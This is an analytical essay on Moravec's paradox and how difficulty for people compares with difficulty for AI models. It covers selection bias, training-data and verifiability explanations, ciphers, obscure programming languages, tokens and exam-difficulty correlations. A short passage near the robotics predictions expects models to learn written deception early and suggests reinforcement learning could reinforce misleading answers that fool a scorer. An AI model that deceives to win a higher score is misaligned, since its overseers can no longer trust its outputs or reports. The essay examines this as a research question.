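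Newell's explanation differs from Narayanan's. In his account, researchers were studying both kinds of task but with different tools, and they wrongly attributed to the tasks a difference that came from the tools. This is a history of the belief, though, and offers no evidence that recognition was as easy to automate as reasoning. Newell also admits to being a partisan in some of these disputes and warns "Reader beware".

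The rest of the chapter gives the myth mixed support. Newell reports that early AI programs could not do the "presumably trivial" tasks that require common sense, which fits the paradox. But he also reports that the theorem-proving programs of the late 1960s soon reached their limits and could handle only trivial tasks. Real mathematics seemed as far away as ever, so higher reasoning was not easy either.

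### McCarthy's games

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had already shown how much machine difficulty varies among intellectual tasks. McCarthy (1971), in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, ranked four board games by how well programs played them:

| Game | Best program at the time | What good play requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kalah | Better than any person | Short-term tactics, with few moves to consider |
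| Checkers | Some draws with the US champion, until he learned its ways | Some strategy, still with few moves |
| Chess | Class C, an amateur level | Plans that narrow down many possible moves |
| Go | Unable to beat a novice | Dividing the board into parts, with over 100 moves to consider |

McCarthy argued that programs do well at a game when people understand the mental mechanisms it requires well enough to program them. Nobody would expect such a wide range from an inversion, because adults regard all four games as tests of intellect. The ranking also predicted the order in which programs would beat top players at the two hardest games. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best go players, in 2016.

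McCarthy did not rate how hard the games are for people, so his list can't show a correlation between human and machine difficulty. But it does show that the conclusion depends heavily on the example chosen. Someone who had picked go in 1971 to represent human reasoning would have concluded that reasoning was extremely hard for machines.

The definition of AI also favoured certain tasks. McCarthy wrote that AI had to mean "making computers solve problems that people are called intelligent for solving". He noted that a program could easily run mazes better than any rat or person, but nobody would consider it especially intelligent. People tend to stop counting such successes among the things AI can do.

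### How selection can reverse a correlation

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks. Of these, 35 are easy for both people and machines, 35 are hard for both, 15 are easy only for people and 15 are easy only for machines. When each task is simply easy or hard, the correlation is

(easy for both × hard for both − easy only for people × easy only for machines) / √(product of the four totals),

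where the totals are the numbers of tasks that are easy for people, hard for people, easy for machines and hard for machines. Each total here is 50, so the correlation is (35 × 35 − 15 × 15) / (50 × 50) = +0.4.

Now suppose researchers notice every task on which people and machines differ, but only a fifth of those on which they agree:

| | All tasks | Tasks researchers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 35 | 7 |
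| Hard for both | 35 | 7 |
| Easy only for people | 15 | 15 |
| Easy only for machines | 15 | 15 |
| Correlation | +0.40 | −0.36 |

Each total is now 22, so the correlation is (7 × 7 − 15 × 15) / (22 × 22), or about −0.36, even though no task has become easier or harder. With these numbers, the correlation turns negative when researchers overlook more than about 57% of the tasks on which people and machines agree.

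Some tests select tasks like this on purpose. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, describes its design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions, excluded any question that leading models answered correctly. Researchers learn little about new models from a test that existing models already pass. But ARC-AGI samples only one of the four combinations, and *Humanity's Last Exam* began with no questions that were easy for the models used to screen it, so neither can show how human and machine difficulty are related in general.

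### Could the inversion still be real?

The arithmetic shows that selection could produce an apparent inversion, but not that it has. The 100 tasks are invented, and nobody has counted the real ones. A fair sample of tasks with a genuine inversion could also give a correlation of −0.36. Selection would also make a genuine inversion look stronger. For example, with 20 tasks in each group where people and machines agree and 30 in each group where they differ, the true correlation is −0.2. Leaving out four fifths of the tasks where they agree changes the measured correlation to −0.76.

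This kind of selection also requires people to know, or guess, how well machines will do before they decide which tasks to count. The early laboratories started work on chess and block-stacking without knowing which would be harder. McCarthy lists "what was easy and what was difficult" as the first thing the field learned from its programs. So selection probably can't explain why the results surprised people, although it may explain why they kept retelling some results and forgot others.

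The tasks researchers choose don't always show an inversion, either. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three AI systems on five families of puzzles, including mazes, Minesweeper and sudoku. The average correlation between human and machine difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work, both people and models scored lower on tasks that took people longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of using a computer, found that 76% of the tasks its makers expected people to find hard were hard for AI agents, compared with 44% of those they expected people to find easy.

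These comparisons all stay within one kind of task, so they don't test Moravec's contrast between reasoning and perception. The exceptions are also common, at 44%. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes them to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen, which seems consistent with Moravec's paradox.

Even if the overall correlation is positive, the exceptions still need an explanation. In the invented example, 15 of the 50 tasks that people find easy are hard for machines. If most of those 15 were physical, the selection view would not explain why.

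### What a fair sample would be

There is no list of all tasks to sample from. Adding single digits could count as one task or as a hundred. Adding 70 such sums to the original 100 tasks would raise the correlation from 0.40 to about 0.58. If every combination contains an endless number of tasks, as at least two do on Narayanan's account, the correlation has no true value until someone decides which tasks to count and how to weight them. This is as much a problem for the claim that the correlation is positive as for the paradox.

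In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, a ready-made list of tasks people do in their jobs, and had 41 language models attempt examples of them. Experienced workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. But they had first used GPT-4 to remove tasks for which a language model would reduce the time needed by less than 10%, and they left out purely physical work.

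Mertens and colleagues tested only the parts of repair work that someone can do in writing, and that choice had a large effect on the results. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of the 22 job families, at 69%, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. Schaal's index, which relies on language models' ratings, put maintenance among the work least exposed to AI. The two results are compatible because the index also includes physical tasks.

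Even a complete list of job tasks would be a selected sample, because employers rarely pay people to do what machines do cheaply, such as adding long columns of figures, or what nobody can do, such as reliably predicting hit songs. The list would therefore leave out some of the same tasks that Narayanan says researchers ignore.

AI researchers test some kinds of work much more than others. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 tests of AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, to American occupations. The tests concentrated overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management made up 1.4% of the tasks and law 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers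 prefer tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers.

This is good evidence that researchers' attention is uneven, but Narayanan describes a different kind of unevenness, in which researchers choose tasks on which people and machines differ. Choosing tasks for convenience could push the correlation in either direction.

Daily life is the other obvious source of tasks. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a set of household activities for simulated robots, began with about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and the how-to website WikiHow. It asked Americans which ones they wanted robots to do, kept the 909 most popular, and added 91 from an earlier version. *Why Automate This?* (2025), a study of which chores people want to automate, showed only household activities in its main charts, partly because sport and leisure are not plausible targets for automation. That choice makes sense for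 designing robots, but it excludes soccer, Narayanan's example of something easy for people and hard for AI. Another problem with everyday tasks is that most adults can do nearly all of them, so human failure rates hardly vary.

Neither source would be enough on its own, but a sample combining both would probably be good enough for the practical question of which human activities machines will take over next. Researchers would need to draw the sample before testing any model, include physical tasks, and weight each task by the hours people spend on it. They would also need to report the correlation both within each kind of task and across all tasks. No one seems to have done this with measured performance.

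### Open-ended reasoning in 2026

Narayanan also claims that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research is "still very much unsolved". On this account, AI does well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and badly elsewhere. The essay suggests that one cause may be the lack of quick, accurate feedback, for example on legal arguments. It also says that much of Narayanan's writing rests on the idea that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth".

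It is no longer a myth in mathematics. Within eleven months of the essay, Levent Alpöge had settled the Riemann hypothesis with help from Claude models, and OpenAI had published the results on open problems that Leech and colleagues describe.

Research mathematics is probably somewhere between chess and law. Checking a proof is a closed domain because the rules are fixed, but finding one can require new concepts, and there are far too many possible steps to search them as a chess program searches moves. AI's early success in it fits Narayanan's suggestion about feedback, since computers can check proofs.

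The evidence on law is less dramatic. Legal work came last in the study by Mertens and colleagues, but workers still judged about half of the answers usable without edits, and the newest models in the study dated from 2025. The tasks were self-contained and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, so the result is little evidence of whether they could run a case for months. "Unsolved" still seems a fair description of replacing a lawyer or a laboratory scientist outright, but not of reasoning in general. Narayanan concedes in the essay that a breakthrough in reasoning could come "tomorrow".

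### Computer vision after 2012

Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, and Narayanan points out that people stopped using it after a breakthrough around 2012. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

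The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. According to Narayanan, researchers had not yet used graphics chips to train the networks. Nobody who looked only at how hard vision had been for the previous fifty years would have predicted the change. Narayanan therefore thinks it is false comfort to assume that robotics will stay hard.

This is a strong argument against treating "hard for machines" as permanent, but Moravec expected machines to match every human ability in time. Progress also came in the order he predicted, with chess in 1997 and object recognition about fifteen years later.

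The breakthrough partly supports Newell as well. AlexNet descended from the Perceptron, so the tools that eventually worked came from the tradition AI had split from in the 1960s. But that tradition had not found vision easy either. McCarthy wrote in 1971 that its methods had had quite limited success, and that nobody knew a mechanism for finding the people in a scene and the positions of their limbs. Both groups struggled with recognition for decades, which makes it hard to call its difficulty a myth.

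### What to expect if the selection view is right

The clearest prediction is that on tests written without AI in mind, such as professional exams, human and machine difficulty should be positively correlated, or unrelated according to the forum version of the view, but not negatively correlated. Longer tasks should also be harder for both people and machines, or at least not easier for machines.

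If the selection view is right, puzzles that people solve and models miss should be common in collections built to find them, and much rarer among puzzles that someone picked without first trying them on a model. If models failed simple puzzles picked this way about as often as they fail the famous ones, that would be strong evidence against the view.

Robotics is a harder test for this view, which doesn't explain why machines would acquire physical skills in general late. A lag confined to a few well-known demonstrations would fit the view, but a lag across nearly all everyday physical tasks, including dull ones that nobody writes about, would count against it.

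The view does not use how easy people find deception and long-horizon planning to forecast how well models will do them. It suggests caution about early examples, because a model that lies cleverly or botches a simple plan gets more attention than one that behaves as expected. Only tests that also count the unremarkable cases can show how common such lies and failures are.

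## The view that training data and checkable answers set the order

GPT-4 could decode one simple cipher far better than another that people would find just as easy. Neither evolution nor selective attention explains this. The training view does, because it holds that a task's difficulty for a model depends on how models learn, not on how hard people find the task. On this view, a language model does well at a task if its training text contains many examples of it, a program can score the model's attempts, and the input contains the information the model needs.

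### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported the cipher result in *Embers of autoregression*. They started from the task that takes up most of a language model's training, which is predicting the next word of internet text. A model looking for the most probable output, given some input, will favour the one with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common that output is in general. When only one answer is correct, the first factor should be zero for all the others, so how common they are shouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are imprecise, so wrong answers get a little probability, and a common wrong answer can then score higher than a rare right one. The estimates should be worst for tasks the model has seldom seen.

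McCoy and colleagues tested this on five models and eleven tasks, most of which a short program could do perfectly. In the cipher task, someone has moved every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and the model has to move it back. The likely answers were sentences from a news site. To make unlikely ones, the researchers replaced some of the words with improbable ones and then shuffled the order. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply:

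| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of the task. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and under 3% with any other. When it failed on a rare shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead, such as a line from *Hamlet*.

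A person who can undo a shift of 13 can presumably undo a shift of 12, so changing the shift affects the task's difficulty far more for machines than for people. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people. They note that people also process likely sentences more easily, but suspect the effect is smaller in people.

The same group repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which had additional training in step-by-step reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared when the tasks got harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i". It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as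 accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write).

Later work is consistent with this view. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a study of automatically written instructions, found that better instructions helped most on uncommon shifts. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models did best when a problem's variables were single letters, as in textbooks, and worst when they were random 20-character strings. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), Cheng, Griffiths and Snell asked small models which shift had produced a random string of letters. No answer was better than any other, yet each model favoured its own set of shifts. None of these studies shows how large the effect is in the strongest models of late 2026.

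### The same problems in rare programming languages

The contrast is larger in programming. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five models 80 short problems in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in the obscure languages, even with the documentation and a chance to correct its errors. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has between 340 and 60,000 times as many projects in Python as in each of these languages.

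These languages are also awkward by design, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, which do little more than move along a tape and change the numbers on it.

A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models run and debug their programs in four of the five languages. GPT-5.4, which had solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems from the documentation alone, solved 79 of the 80, mostly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, it solved 29.

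The results partly support the training view, since the model succeeded by turning a rare task into a common one. They also make the view harder to use for forecasting, because a model with tools may be able to do the same with many rare tasks. Rarity also did not predict how scores ranked among the obscure languages. Brainfuck has about 2,000 projects on GitHub and Whitespace has 125, but the six agents averaged 35% in Brainfuck and 84% in Whitespace.

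### Answers that a program can check

The supply of text can't be the whole explanation, because o1 improved on rare tasks without those tasks becoming more common online. o1's reasoning training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. This method needs no human examples, but it needs reliable scores.

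In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that help:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The score closely tracks quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, rather than only passed or failed.

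A sudoku takes longer to solve than to check. Checking every factual statement in an essay, however, may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument later that year in *Verifiability*. He asks whether an AI can practise a task, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each. He contrasts this with the 1980s, when the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify its steps.

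This contrast helps explain Moravec's own examples, which long predate models trained on text. Programmers could write down rules for checkers and calculus but not for seeing a cup. McCarthy explained the ranking of his four games similarly. So on the training view, the order in which machines gained abilities should have depended at first on which tasks people could write rules for and, after the method changed, on which tasks they could supply examples of or check.

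Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to check. But Wei also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the sample contains almost no uncheckable tasks to compare with, the problem Narayanan complained about.

The mathematics results of 2026 are better evidence, because both essays were written before them and Karpathy named mathematics and code as fields where AI might surpass the top experts. However, models were already improving quickly in both fields, and Erdil had made a similar forecast for different reasons.

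### Checkable but late, uncheckable but early

Several tasks don't fit a simple rule that models master checkable tasks first. A program can instantly check a message decoded from a shift cipher, yet GPT-4 failed at nearly all shifts when it could already write a fluent essay. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, workers had to judge the answers because a program couldn't, and they still found most of the answers usable.

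Essays came early because the internet is full of them. Karpathy calls imitation a weaker method than practice, but for prose it worked first. The training view therefore needs both text and checking, and the two together suggest a rough order:

| | A program can check attempts | No cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| **Many examples** | Early, and eventually beyond experts: Python, school mathematics | Fluent early, expert later: essays, conversation |
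| **Few examples** | Late until someone sets up practice: obscure languages | Last: running a company |

The view is most useful, and easiest to misread, in the lower left cell. Checkable answers help train a model only if a company decides to build exercises around them, and Sharma and Chopra argue that nobody has a commercial reason to do so for Brainfuck. Researchers' attention can therefore change what machines can do, as well as what people believe about them.

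How easy a task is to check can also change. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of software tests can make a slow check fast. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, a reply to Karpathy, warns that verification may prove harder than training the models.

Some problems also remain hard even when their answers can be checked. OpenAI's model made no progress on most of the open problems it attempted, although any proof can in principle be checked. Wei's rule covers tasks that are "possible to solve" and sets no deadline, so any failure could be put down to the task being impossible or not solved yet. Wei's more specific forecast, that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, could be shown to be wrong.

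### Letters hidden inside tokens

Language models became well known for failing to count the r's in "strawberry". Spelling is only a few thousand years old, so on the evolutionary view counting letters should be easy for machines, and an ordinary program does it instantly. Language models have trouble partly because software splits their input into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and gives the model a number for each. The number doesn't show which letters the token contains.

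Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Byte Language Models*. They trained models that read tokens and models that read single bytes (single letters, in English text) on about the same amount of text. They tested both kinds on CUTE, which includes spelling words and swapping or deleting letters. The smallest byte model scored 99% and the smallest token model 70%. Byte and token models fifteen times larger scored 99.9% and 81%. The byte models also did more computation per word and had some extra components, so encoding may not account for the whole gap.

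A model with direct access to letters can still struggle to manipulate them. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte model spelled 97% of words correctly and a token model 92%, but they succeeded at deleting a letter only 22% and 16% of the time, respectively. Practice also helps models without direct access to letters. *Bolmo* (2025) reports that a token model's CUTE score rose from 57% to 73% after further training in which spelling and similar exercises made up about 0.04% of the data. A byte version reached 79%.

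Reasoning nearly closes the gap between token and byte models. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted an existing model, Qwen3.8-27B, from tokens to bytes. When the models had to answer at once, the conversion raised the CUTE score from 75% to 84%. When they could reason first, the token version scored 89% and the byte version 91%, probably because a model can spell a word out and then work from the separate letters. The conversion also lowered accuracy at picking out a Chinese character with the same pronunciation as another, from 96.5% to 57.5%, because the model had to relearn facts it had attached to the old tokens.

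People now attribute too many model failures to tokens. McCoy and colleagues tested their models and found that they could spell their tokens, so tokens alone don't explain the cipher results. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) had seven models count the items in short lists. All seven did better with random strings than with common words, although the strings used about four times as many tokens per item. When a model answered wrongly, a simple statistical readout of its internal activity could still recover the right count 85 to 96% of the time. One model was right every time with ten common words but only 5% of the time with eleven.

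Some counting errors seem to arise when the model produces its answer, after it has the information. GPT-4 counted words most accurately when the correct count was a multiple of ten, and such numbers are common in text. Remembered answers can also interfere. In an example from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a reasoning model finds the r's in "strawberry" at positions three, eight and nine, then questions this result, writing that it remembers there being two.

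### Skills that nobody writes down

The training view could also explain the apparent inversion. People write textbooks, worked examples and forum answers about things they find hard. They seldom explain how to pick up a cup, because readers already know how. A model trained on text therefore gets thousands of lessons in calculus and very few in what everyone takes for granted. Minsky had already observed that we overlook the mental processes that work flawlessly, which means we can't describe them either.

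Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, reports that models that are excellent at code and mathematics can go wrong when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to get there too, which hardly anyone would bother to write down. One anecdote can't show that missing text caused the error, but the argument predicts this kind of failure.

The argument is plausible, but it predicts an inversion over only part of the range of difficulty. People write a lot about easy things, such as meals, weather and gossip, and very little about problems that nobody can solve. Text is probably most plentiful for skills that people can learn but need to be taught, which would favour school and university subjects over both common sense and the most difficult research. The amount of text can also depend on convention. Shifting letters by 13 places is as easy as shifting them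 by 12, but it appears more often in text because it is the customary cipher.

Skills that nobody has written down may be recorded in other ways. A computer can learn to recognise cats from enough labelled photographs without anyone explaining how, and this is roughly how computer vision stopped being an example of the paradox. Robots still lack a comparable supply of recorded movement to learn from.

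This view may conflict with Moravec's less than it seems. Evolution could explain why people perform some skills without conscious effort, and that lack of effort could explain why they neither programmed those skills nor wrote them down. The two views differ on what would happen if someone supplied the missing data. If data matter most, giving robots as much experience as a child should close most of the gap, but if the brain's algorithms matter most, the robots should still lag well behind.

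### Does the view only explain results afterwards?

A sceptic can object that someone will always explain a model's success or failure by assuming that it had or lacked the relevant data. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't check that assumption.

The objection is fair against broad claims about jobs but much weaker against the experiments. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training task and used web text, not the models' scores, to measure how common each task was. They also correctly predicted that the likelihood of the input would matter less than that of the output. In 23 of 25 combinations of model and task, accuracy depended significantly on how likely the answer was. Models were also generally better at encoding the more common of five versions of Pig Latin, even though these differ only by a letter or so in how they treat words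 beginning with a vowel.

Researchers can also change the supposed cause and see whether difficulty changes with it, as the byte models and the spelling exercises show, whereas they can't rerun evolution to test an evolutionary explanation. No one has yet run a test across many kinds of work that rates the supply of data and the quality of the available checks before seeing how models do. Schaal's index comes closest, but its ratings are estimates by language models.

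### Predictions for exams, puzzles, long tasks and robots

Models should do well on exams because exams come with textbooks and answer keys. Within an exam, they should fail mainly on rare facts and unusual answers. Students often find these hard too, so difficulty for students and difficulty for models should be positively but weakly correlated. A question that students miss because it needs a long but standard calculation should give models little trouble.

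Models should fail at simple puzzles that look like a famous puzzle but have a different answer, or when the encoding hides something they need to solve the puzzle. These failures should disappear quickly once a company generates automatically scored practice problems, while failures of unwritten common sense should last longer.

For tasks of the same length, agents should do better in software and mathematics than in fields where the work is hard to score. Length should matter most when feedback comes only at the end. Models should therefore learn to write good plans before they learn to carry out long ones, because text contains many plans, while each practice attempt at a long one takes a long time and gives a single score.

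Robots are a useful test because the training and evolutionary views can imply different orders. If only a skill's evolutionary age mattered, robots would master walking after tool use, because walking is older. But a simulator can let a robot fall over millions of times and score every attempt, while a sticking screw or folding cloth is harder to simulate. The training view therefore suggests that robots should run over rough ground before they can reliably do ordinary repairs.

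Written deception should appear early, because novels, news and forums contain many examples of lying. Reinforcement learning could strengthen it wherever a misleading answer scores higher than an honest one. If so, how soon models deceive well depends more on how easily an answer can fool the scorer than on how hard people find lying.

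## Whether models fail on the exam questions that people fail

The evolutionary, selection and training views disagree about why some tasks are hard for machines, but all three are compatible with models mostly failing the exam questions that people fail. Exam results are therefore of limited use for choosing between them. The results can show whether, within a subject, models do better on the questions people find harder, and how strongly human and machine difficulty are related. The training view predicts a weak positive relation.

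### Four exams that students had already taken

Li and colleagues have the best data, because the difficulty figures for their four exams come from real test-takers. The medical licensing exam has 667 questions, and the Cambridge English reading exam has 793. The other two are the SAT's reading and writing section, with 1,338 questions, and its mathematics section, with 1,385. The SAT questions are labelled only easy, medium or hard, while the medical and Cambridge questions have continuous difficulty scores.

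The table compares these human difficulties with the Rasch difficulties for the 21 language models:

| Exam | Rank correlation | All questions that over 90% of models solve | Hardest third for people that over 90% of models solve | Easiest third for people that most models fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.134 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.309 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
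| SAT reading and writing | 0.304 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.386 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

All four correlations are positive, so none of the exams shows an inversion. Even the lowest is probably not due to chance, because 667 unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation further than 0.08 from zero only about one time in twenty.

The last column is the clearest evidence against an inversion, in which models would often fail the questions that people find easiest. If a third of each exam counts as easy, there were about 1,400 easy questions, and most models failed only about seven of them (six in SAT mathematics and one in Cambridge reading).

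Models do slightly worse on the medical questions that students find hardest than on the others. Nearly all models solve 70.4% of the hardest third and 75.6% of the medical questions overall, which implies about 78% of the questions outside the hardest third. So the 70.4% is not evidence of an inversion, though Li and colleagues present it as a sign of how far models and people diverge. The gap is much larger in SAT mathematics, where nearly all models solve 32% of the hardest third and about 66% of the rest.

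These figures depend heavily on the weaker models. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study on average, missed about 36 of the 667 medical questions, while Llama2-7B missed about 190. Most of the information about which questions are hard for machines therefore comes from models that were already old in 2025. Testing only strong models might give a different correlation, and the estimate would certainly be less precise because there would be so few errors to analyse.

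### How much saturation weakens the correlation

Saturated questions push the correlation towards zero, whatever the true relation is. Students may fail one such question 10% of the time and another 60%, but if 20 of the 21 models solve both, any difference in machine difficulty may be due to one weak model's mistake.

The size of this effect is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose that models and students would rank the questions identically, but that the models always solve the easiest ones, which make up a share s of the exam. These questions then tie for last place in machine difficulty. On a long exam the correlation can be no higher than

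√(1 − s³).

If random slips put the saturated questions in an arbitrary order instead of leaving them tied, the correlation falls to 1 − s³. For the medical exam, where s = 0.756, the correlation would be 0.75 with ties and 0.57 with an arbitrary order. A weaker correlation shrinks in roughly the same proportion, so without saturation the exam's correlation of 0.134 might have been about 0.18 to 0.24. The same correction would raise the SAT mathematics correlation to between 0.42 and 0.46 and would hardly change the Cambridge result.

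Saturation explains part of the low figure for medicine, but probably not most of it. SAT mathematics is also more saturated than Cambridge reading and still has a higher correlation.

The training view could explain the rest. A medical student may fail a question because the fact is obscure or because they heard it in a lecture two years ago and forgot it. These causes affect a model much less, because it was trained on many textbooks and forgets less. But both students and models have more chances to make a mistake in a long calculation. This explanation fits the results, though it remains a guess because Li and colleagues did not sort the questions by why students failed them.

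A finer measure than right or wrong can recover some of the information lost to saturation. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) recorded the probability that each of 13 models gave to the correct option on the same 667 medical questions and another 528 from the licensing exam for American physician assistants. This measure distinguishes a model that gives the correct option 99% from one that gives it 40%, though both may answer correctly.

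On the medical exam, the best correlation between question difficulty for students and any single model's right and wrong answers was 0.270. Using the models' probabilities instead, the best correlation was 0.327. On the physician assistants' exam, the figures were 0.269 and 0.386. These are the best results out of 13 models, so they somewhat overstate the typical correlation. But correlations were higher with probabilities on both exams, as one would expect if right-or-wrong scoring missed real differences.

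The first of these figures is also twice what Li and colleagues found with 21 models on the same exam. Some of that difference must come from picking the best of 13, but the difference still suggests that the correlation depends a good deal on which models are tested.

Models' ratings of question difficulty match people's failures more closely than the models' own failures do. When Xiong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to rate the difficulty of each question, its ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.443 on the medical exam and 0.488 on the other exam. The best combination of signals from smaller models predicted difficulty about equally well.

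Even these figures are far from 1, partly because exam writers follow guidelines that forbid padding, misleading details and overcomplicated wording, so the remaining differences in difficulty are hard to see in the text. Compared with these figures, the 0.3 to 0.4 that Li and colleagues found outside medicine is not negligible.

### Competition mathematics

*RIDE* reports a correlation of about −0.52 between questions' rated difficulty and models' accuracy. The minus sign means that models did worse on questions rated harder, as a person would, not that the order of difficulty was inverted.

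The figure is also not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because *RIDE* grouped its 2,000 difficult mathematics questions by difficulty level and correlated difficulty level with the models' average accuracy at each level. Averaging usually gives stronger correlations because the peculiarities of individual questions cancel out. For individual questions, the correlation between human ratings and machine difficulty was only 0.34, close to the result for SAT mathematics.

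A correlation of −0.52 is surprisingly weak for averages. *RIDE* also reports Kendall's correlation, which compares the number of pairs in the expected order with the number in the reverse order. Its value of −0.5111 is exactly what ten difficulty levels would give if accuracy were lower at the harder level in 34 of the 45 possible pairs and higher in the other 11. The question set concentrates on hard problems, so some of the easier levels may contain too few questions for a reliable average.

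The measure of how hard the questions are for people is also weaker than in Li and colleagues' study, because no students sat the 2,000 questions. The ratings are judgments of how hard a problem should be, and language models can assign them automatically. They follow a standard from Art of Problem Solving, an organisation that trains students for mathematics competitions.

Another experiment in *RIDE* may help explain why the relation isn't stronger. The researchers trained a model to rewrite competition problems so that other models would fail them more often. Some of the rewrites changed only the surface, by rephrasing the problem, adding irrelevant details or replacing the numbers. Accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on problems that had been easy for a group of ten models, and from 62.5% to 44% on those that had been hard for them.

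If people would find the new versions as easy as the old ones, part of what makes a problem hard for a model is wording that people can ignore. *RIDE* assumes people would find them equally easy but doesn't test this, and irrelevant details can confuse students too. The strongest models were also much less sensitive to rewriting in general. On rewritten problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, GPT-5's score fell from 93% to 87% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 90%, while Llama 4 Scout's fell from 30% to 3%.

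### Models that imitate students

Since strong models make too few mistakes to show which questions are hard, several groups have asked models to answer as a weaker student would. When Li and colleagues simply told models to act as a weak student, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. The models were also poor at predicting their own errors. Given one question it would get wrong and one it would get right, a model rated the first as more difficult only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

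*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* tried more detailed instructions. It used answers from 536 middle-school pupils to 15 questions on subtracting fractions. Eight versions of recent models each took the same test 536 times, at first with only a request to predict a typical student's answers. The rank correlations between simulated and real difficulty ranged from 0.00 to 0.66. Saturation was again part of the problem, as 64% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated students answered every question correctly.

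The researchers then told the models which of five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, each imaginary student had mastered. For Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched the real pupils'. Most of the other versions improved too, although two Qwen models did slightly worse when the skills were assigned at random.

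The correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence that the questions people find hard are also hard for models, because the instructions told the model which kinds of question to get wrong. The experiment does show that a good model can identify the skills a fraction problem requires, and that students who lack more skills fail more questions.

Models are worst at imitating the least able people. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), models simulated people answering questions about their use of computers and mobile devices. Among real people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% gave the lowest possible answer to every question about using a PC, but none of the simulated people in that group did.

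### A null result from grading

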